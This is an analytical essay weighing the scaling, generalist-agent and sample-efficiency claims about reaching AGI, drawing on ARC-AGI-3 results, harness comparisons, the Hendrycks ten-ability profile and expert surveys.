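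In the last period, the AI has to learn the rest of the world's work. Forethought concedes that a trained network transfers badly, but argues that learning methods transfer well, as AlphaZero's did between chess and Go. So a sample-efficient method invented in a data centre should also work on ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

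The essay accepts that a shortage of compute, rather than data, could very plausibly block the explosion. Some improvements help only when training runs get bigger, and the amount of hardware grows slowly during a software-driven explosion.

#### Reed's objection

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that an isolated data centre can't produce general superintelligence, however good its researchers are. He thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, and companies have nothing for it to practise most jobs on. The internet has plenty of advice about running a company or negotiating, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing either. Code is an exception because the text is itself the work. Reed says better sample efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data.

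He doesn't think simulation can supply what's missing, because researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether their simulation of it is any good. He points out that even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Some of the information also doesn't exist yet, such as what customers will pay for a new product that nobody has offered them.

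Reed is right that a machine can't leave the data centre already able to do every job. But if it learned as efficiently as a person, it would need only about as much practice as a person. Forethought also accepts that AI would need real data from each occupation. The two essays differ mostly on how long collecting that data would take and whether companies would agree to share it.

Reed's more serious objection is to ask how researchers in a data centre could tell which of two continual-learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought's essay, published four months later, contains an answer. Researchers could develop a method on mathematics and programming, then test it on unrelated digital tasks such as a video game, accounting software or an old government computer system. A method that worked on all of these would probably work on many other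 tasks.

This is a sensible way to test learning methods, and a laboratory could begin now. Its weakness is that digital tasks tend to give quick, clear feedback. A method researchers chose because it did well on those tasks might still be poor at jobs where it takes months to find out whether a decision was right.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Even without help from AI, a new paradigm might arrive soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, the rule that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. Modern deep learning dates from around 2010, so he expects the next advance of that size in about sixteen. He gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as big as transformers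 within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

His figures match a simple formula. If something is T years old, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

T / (T + t)

For T = 9 and t = 3, this is 9/12, or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of a replacement within three years. The formula also gives a 10 per cent chance that the wait will exceed 81 years, which Alexander doesn't mention. The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in the current paradigm's life.

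Alexander's own list of breakthroughs allows a rough test of the formula. In 1970, three years after the date he gives for multi-layer networks, it would have put the chance of waiting another 40 years at 7 per cent, and the wait did last that long. In 2009 it would have given a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough within a year, and deep learning arrived. Such misses are bound to occur just after one breakthrough and just before the next, so they don't refute the formula, but they do show that the age of a paradigm is little help in predicting the next breakthrough at any particular time.

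Another reasonable assumption is that breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate, however long ago the last one was. There have been two since 2010, deep learning and the transformer. That is one every eight years, which gives a 25 per cent chance of another within 2.3 years. Counting from 1967 gives one every 29.5 years, and a 25 per cent chance of another within 8.5 years. Alexander's three to five years falls within this range, which depends almost entirely on where the count begins.

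He thinks his estimate is, if anything, too slow. New ideas may get harder to find, but the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, and AI can increasingly help them. He also expects little delay after the discovery. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up their computing power, which they have now done. That may be too optimistic if the new method runs badly on chips and software designed for transformers.

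A bigger gap in the argument is that an advance as important as the transformer may not be the one AGI needs. It might make models ten times cheaper but leave them just as bad at learning on the job. If half of all such advances would supply what is missing, the chance that the next one does so within three years falls from 25 per cent to about 12.

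## What evidence would decide between the claims

People who forecast the next paradigm assume that today's methods lack something, and experiments could test that assumption. Supporters of each of the three claims can also make predictions that could turn out wrong, provided they state them beforehand.

A laboratory could test the scaling claim by fixing a training recipe, training models on several small compute budgets and measuring a wide range of abilities. It would then publish a forecast of how well models with 10 and 100 times the compute would do on each ability, especially the weakest, and train those models to check. Under the Chinchilla formula, 100 times the compute roughly halves the part of the loss that scaling can reduce, so an ability that depends on loss should have a good chance to improve. If the forecast for long-term planning was 30 per cent and the largest model scored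 zero, the claim would have failed for that recipe at that size, although a defender could still hope for improvement from a thousandfold increase.

The laboratory could run this test without bigger computers by starting at 1 per cent of the budget it already has. The obstacle is mostly commercial, because the laboratory would have to spend the full budget without using any improvement it discovered along the way.

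OpenAI came close to such a test with GPT-4 in 2023. Besides the loss, it predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The predictions were mostly accurate. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and a test of whether scaling is enough depends most on the tasks that small models can't do.

To test the generalist claim, researchers could withhold whole families of tasks, such as everything to do with music, and train agents on 10, 20, 40 and 80 other families. They would then count how many examples each agent needs to learn the withheld tasks. If the agents need 400 examples after 10 families, 200 after 20, and 100 after either 40 or 80, extra variety has stopped helping.

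Jason Wei and colleagues at Google ran a small version of this with language tasks in 2021. They fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on a growing number of task groups and tested it on groups they had left out. Its performance generally improved as they added groups. But similar training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at the withheld tasks, so the benefit of breadth depended on scale. The withheld tasks were also not very new to a model trained on much of the web. A strict test would have to remove every trace of music from trillions of training tokens, and nobody appears to have tried this with a leading model. Inventing new tasks after training is easier.

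A test of the sample-efficiency claim would give people and machines the same number of hours to learn the same unfamiliar jobs from the same materials. Researchers can't match priors exactly, but they can choose jobs in which neither side has much of a head start, such as applying the tax code of an invented country. They would test both groups again weeks later to see what they had retained. Only a machine that learned the full range of jobs as efficiently as people, and still couldn't match them, would refute the claim. Researchers have made such comparisons with games that take minutes or hours to learn, but apparently not with a job that takes months.

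### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The closest thing to a fair comparison of learning speed is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The earlier ARC puzzles came with worked examples, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, select a square or undo a move. The player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

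The designers tried to match priors through their choice of games. As in the earlier puzzles, players need only near-innate knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as gravity. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, so knowing that keys open doors does not help. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether a program that solved two games could be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and these are harder than the public ones and have different rules.

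The score for each level depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions people take and a is the number the agent takes. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. One that takes five times as many scores 4 per cent, and the foundation stops the attempt at that point to save money. An agent can score slightly more than 100 per cent on a level by taking fewer actions than people, but a cap on each game prevents the extra from making up for levels it fails. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action.

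Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. When the foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means only that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The scoring is more demanding than this suggests, because h is roughly the median among those who completed the level, excluding everyone who failed. An ordinary person would therefore probably score well below 100 per cent.

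### From half a per cent to a hundred

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. With five levels to a game, an agent could get that score by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and failing everything else. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the blogger Alberto, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent by the summer, up from 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 three months earlier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16 per cent in July.

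In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when a game gets long. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

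There are later results too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores from the foundation's December announcement for three more models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (launch) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
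| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games. But within six months, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a compact notation to record where objects were, how they behaved and what to do next. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can't learn anything unfamiliar quickly.

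It is weaker evidence of the kind of learning people do at work. A game usually takes a person less than ten minutes, follows fixed rules and has a definite end. The model doesn't have to remember one game when it starts the next. The score also doesn't include the cost of reasoning. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 each, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished.

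### What counts as "the model alone"

GPT-6 Astra had the same parameters in both harnesses, so the difference in scores came from what each harness let it retain. The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings, but at the "high" setting the scores were 54.8 and 99.9 per cent, a gap of 45 points.

With the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from "none" to "max" added 27.5 points. With the Provider Adapter, the same change added only 1.9, because the model already scored 96.7 per cent at "none". The effect of reasoning effort therefore depends on the harness, much as the value of a new architecture can depend on the training budget.

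A model can't play a game without some software to show it the screen and store what it has done. The Standard harness therefore tests the model together with one particular kind of memory. It makes comparisons between companies fairer because every model gets the same kind. The Provider Adapter may be fairer for comparisons with people, since the human players kept their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, and it now reports both scores.

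OpenAI complained about the testing conditions in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the official 7.8 per cent, but the two figures probably come from different sets of games, since the increase between them is nearly fivefold and OpenAI's title claims a threefold one. Chollet replied that it is fair to use general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark.

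Experiments with an older model show why he makes this distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. A good way of keeping notes may help with almost any task, but when people work out a strategy for one kind of game, the model's score with it mostly reflects their ingenuity.

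#### What OpenAI and ARC Prize conclude

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman predicted people would look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added that "it might be about this model". ARC Prize calls the model's result on its games meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that the model is AGI and says the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. It had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

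The evidence supports ARC Prize's more cautious view. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with an offline system that scored 72.56 per cent. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score with the Standard harness, though on a different set of private games. If a system entered in a contest for this one benchmark can do so well, a high score doesn't guarantee general ability.

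GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter, is still unreliable at some office work. On a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports, it answered only 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, which matters more for the argument that AI could invent its own missing methods.

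### A profile of ten abilities

A single benchmark can't show which abilities improve and which don't. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a broader measure in *A Definition of AGI*, which describes AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted human tests to measure AI on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to classify human mental abilities. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

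| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. If it stayed at zero at every scale, improvement in the other abilities could not raise the total above 90, and the model would still lack an ability that a well-educated adult has. That result could refute the claim that scaling is enough, even if the total kept rising.

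Memory performance will probably stay flat under fixed-recipe scaling, because a model without saved notes or continual learning forgets each session, however large it is. Adding a memory would change the recipe, though a supporter of the last-ingredient version of the scaling claim may see this as a small addition.

A single zero proves little, though, because GPT-4 also scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7. An ability would count against scaling only if its score stayed flat through large increases in compute and then improved when developers changed the method.

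The foundation says in *ARC-AGI-3* that this happened with ARC-AGI-1. It reports that larger-scale pretraining brought little progress on those puzzles between 2019 and 2024, and that scores rose once developers trained models to reason at length. In March 2026 the latest models still did poorly without such reasoning. This is probably the clearest case against the 2020 version of the scaling claim, although the foundation designed the test and gives no scores for the recent models.

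#### Disputes over the weighting

Equal weights are simple, but the theory doesn't require them. If storing memories counted for 30 per cent of the total and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 44. If the total were a product instead of a sum, both models would score zero. If AGI requires every ability, the lowest score matters more than the total.

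*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The list of abilities comes from an established theory, but Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose the weights, adapt the tests and decide how to treat memory. The definition also doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. The list leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from the original theory, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, so a system could score 100 even if it couldn't use its hands.

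That paper, from November 2026, still uses the scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues, which suggests no widely accepted update exists for newer models. GPT-6 Astra would presumably score higher on reasoning than GPT-5. Its score for storing memories is harder to guess because it depends on which memory software the testers allow.

### Three ways the evidence can mislead

Developers may have prepared a model for a test without outsiders knowing. A private set of questions prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a company can generate millions of similar questions and train on those. The foundation thinks this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps by accident. Those puzzles use number codes for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct codes in its reasoning, although nobody had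 told it the codes or mentioned ARC.

This shows that Gemini 3 had probably seen ARC material in training, but not that it had memorised the rules of the private puzzles. The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation released sample games in July 2025 and later models may have practised on imitations of them. This matters even more for the generalist claim than for scaling, because an agent that succeeds at a withheld task after training on a thousand close copies has not shown that broad training helps with new tasks.

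Tests also stop being informative once models reach top marks, which took only about six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent halves the errors but looks trivial, and two models that both score 100 per cent may differ greatly on harder problems. People who look only at the old test could conclude either that progress has stopped or that AI has mastered everything the test was supposed to represent.

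People often credit the success of a whole system to one part of it. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, as though the new model explained the whole difference. But the scores came from different harnesses, and the Astra score comparable to Sol's was 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the publication's own launch coverage made this mistake.

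Even the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent doesn't measure the effect of scale, because OpenAI changed more than the amount of compute between the two models. Separating the causes would take a controlled experiment like Patel and Han's.

### What experts think

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of AI researchers. Of the 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Critics of scaling often cite this figure.

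The wording is closer to the sufficiency claim than that of most survey questions, but it doesn't specify a date or an amount of compute. "Current approaches" might mean pretraining alone, or it might include the RL and long reasoning that OpenAI had introduced six months earlier. The result is not a forecast that AGI is far away, because someone who expected AGI in 2028 from one further invention could have agreed with the 76 per cent.

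About two thirds of the 475 respondents worked in universities. They may have been more independent than people whose employers sell AI, but many couldn't have seen the newest unreleased models. A random sample of 475 AI researchers would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but people chose whether to respond, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Since the survey, models have proved new theorems and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. A respondent who took "current approaches" to include RL should probably be less confident now, because more of the same kind of training contributed to these results. One who meant pretraining alone can point out that developers needed new methods to get these results. The published figure doesn't show how many respondents had each meaning in mind. A better survey would describe a training recipe in detail, name an amount of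 compute and ask the same people again every year.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts collected in spring 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The forecasts used a demanding definition of AGI, under which an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

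The two surveys are compatible because the AAAI asked whether one route would work, while the institute asked when AGI would arrive by any route. An expert who answered 2050 might expect decades of scaling or a breakthrough in 2045. The institute also warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Expert forecasts can also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys in 2022 and 2023, and that rewording the same definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. These surveys show what researchers believe, but they are much weaker evidence about whether any factor is sufficient for AGI than a forecast that can be checked against a trained model.

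### Observations that would change the balance

| Observation | Strengthens | Weakens | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen recipe's weakest abilities improve as forecast at 10 and 100 times the compute | Scaling | – | OpenAI forecast some programming scores for GPT-4 but left out the hardest problems |
| An ability stays flat as compute grows, then improves after a change of method | – | Scaling with the old recipe | ARC-AGI-1, by the foundation's account |
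| Agents need ever fewer examples of withheld tasks as training covers more families | Generalist agent | – | Partial support from language tasks in 2021 |
| Extra task families stop helping with withheld ones | – | Generalist agent | Nobody appears to have run a large enough test |
| A model with an unchanged recipe learns new jobs as efficiently as people once it is large enough | Scaling | The view that efficient learning needs a new method | Models learn short games quickly, but after changes of method |
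| A machine learns efficiently across the full range of human jobs and then matches capable people at them | Sample efficiency | – | No such machine exists |
| A machine learns just as efficiently across that range but still can't match capable people | – | Sample efficiency | No such machine exists |
| New memory software greatly improves an unchanged model | The view that the whole system matters | Scaling, if its supporters credit the gain to model size | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
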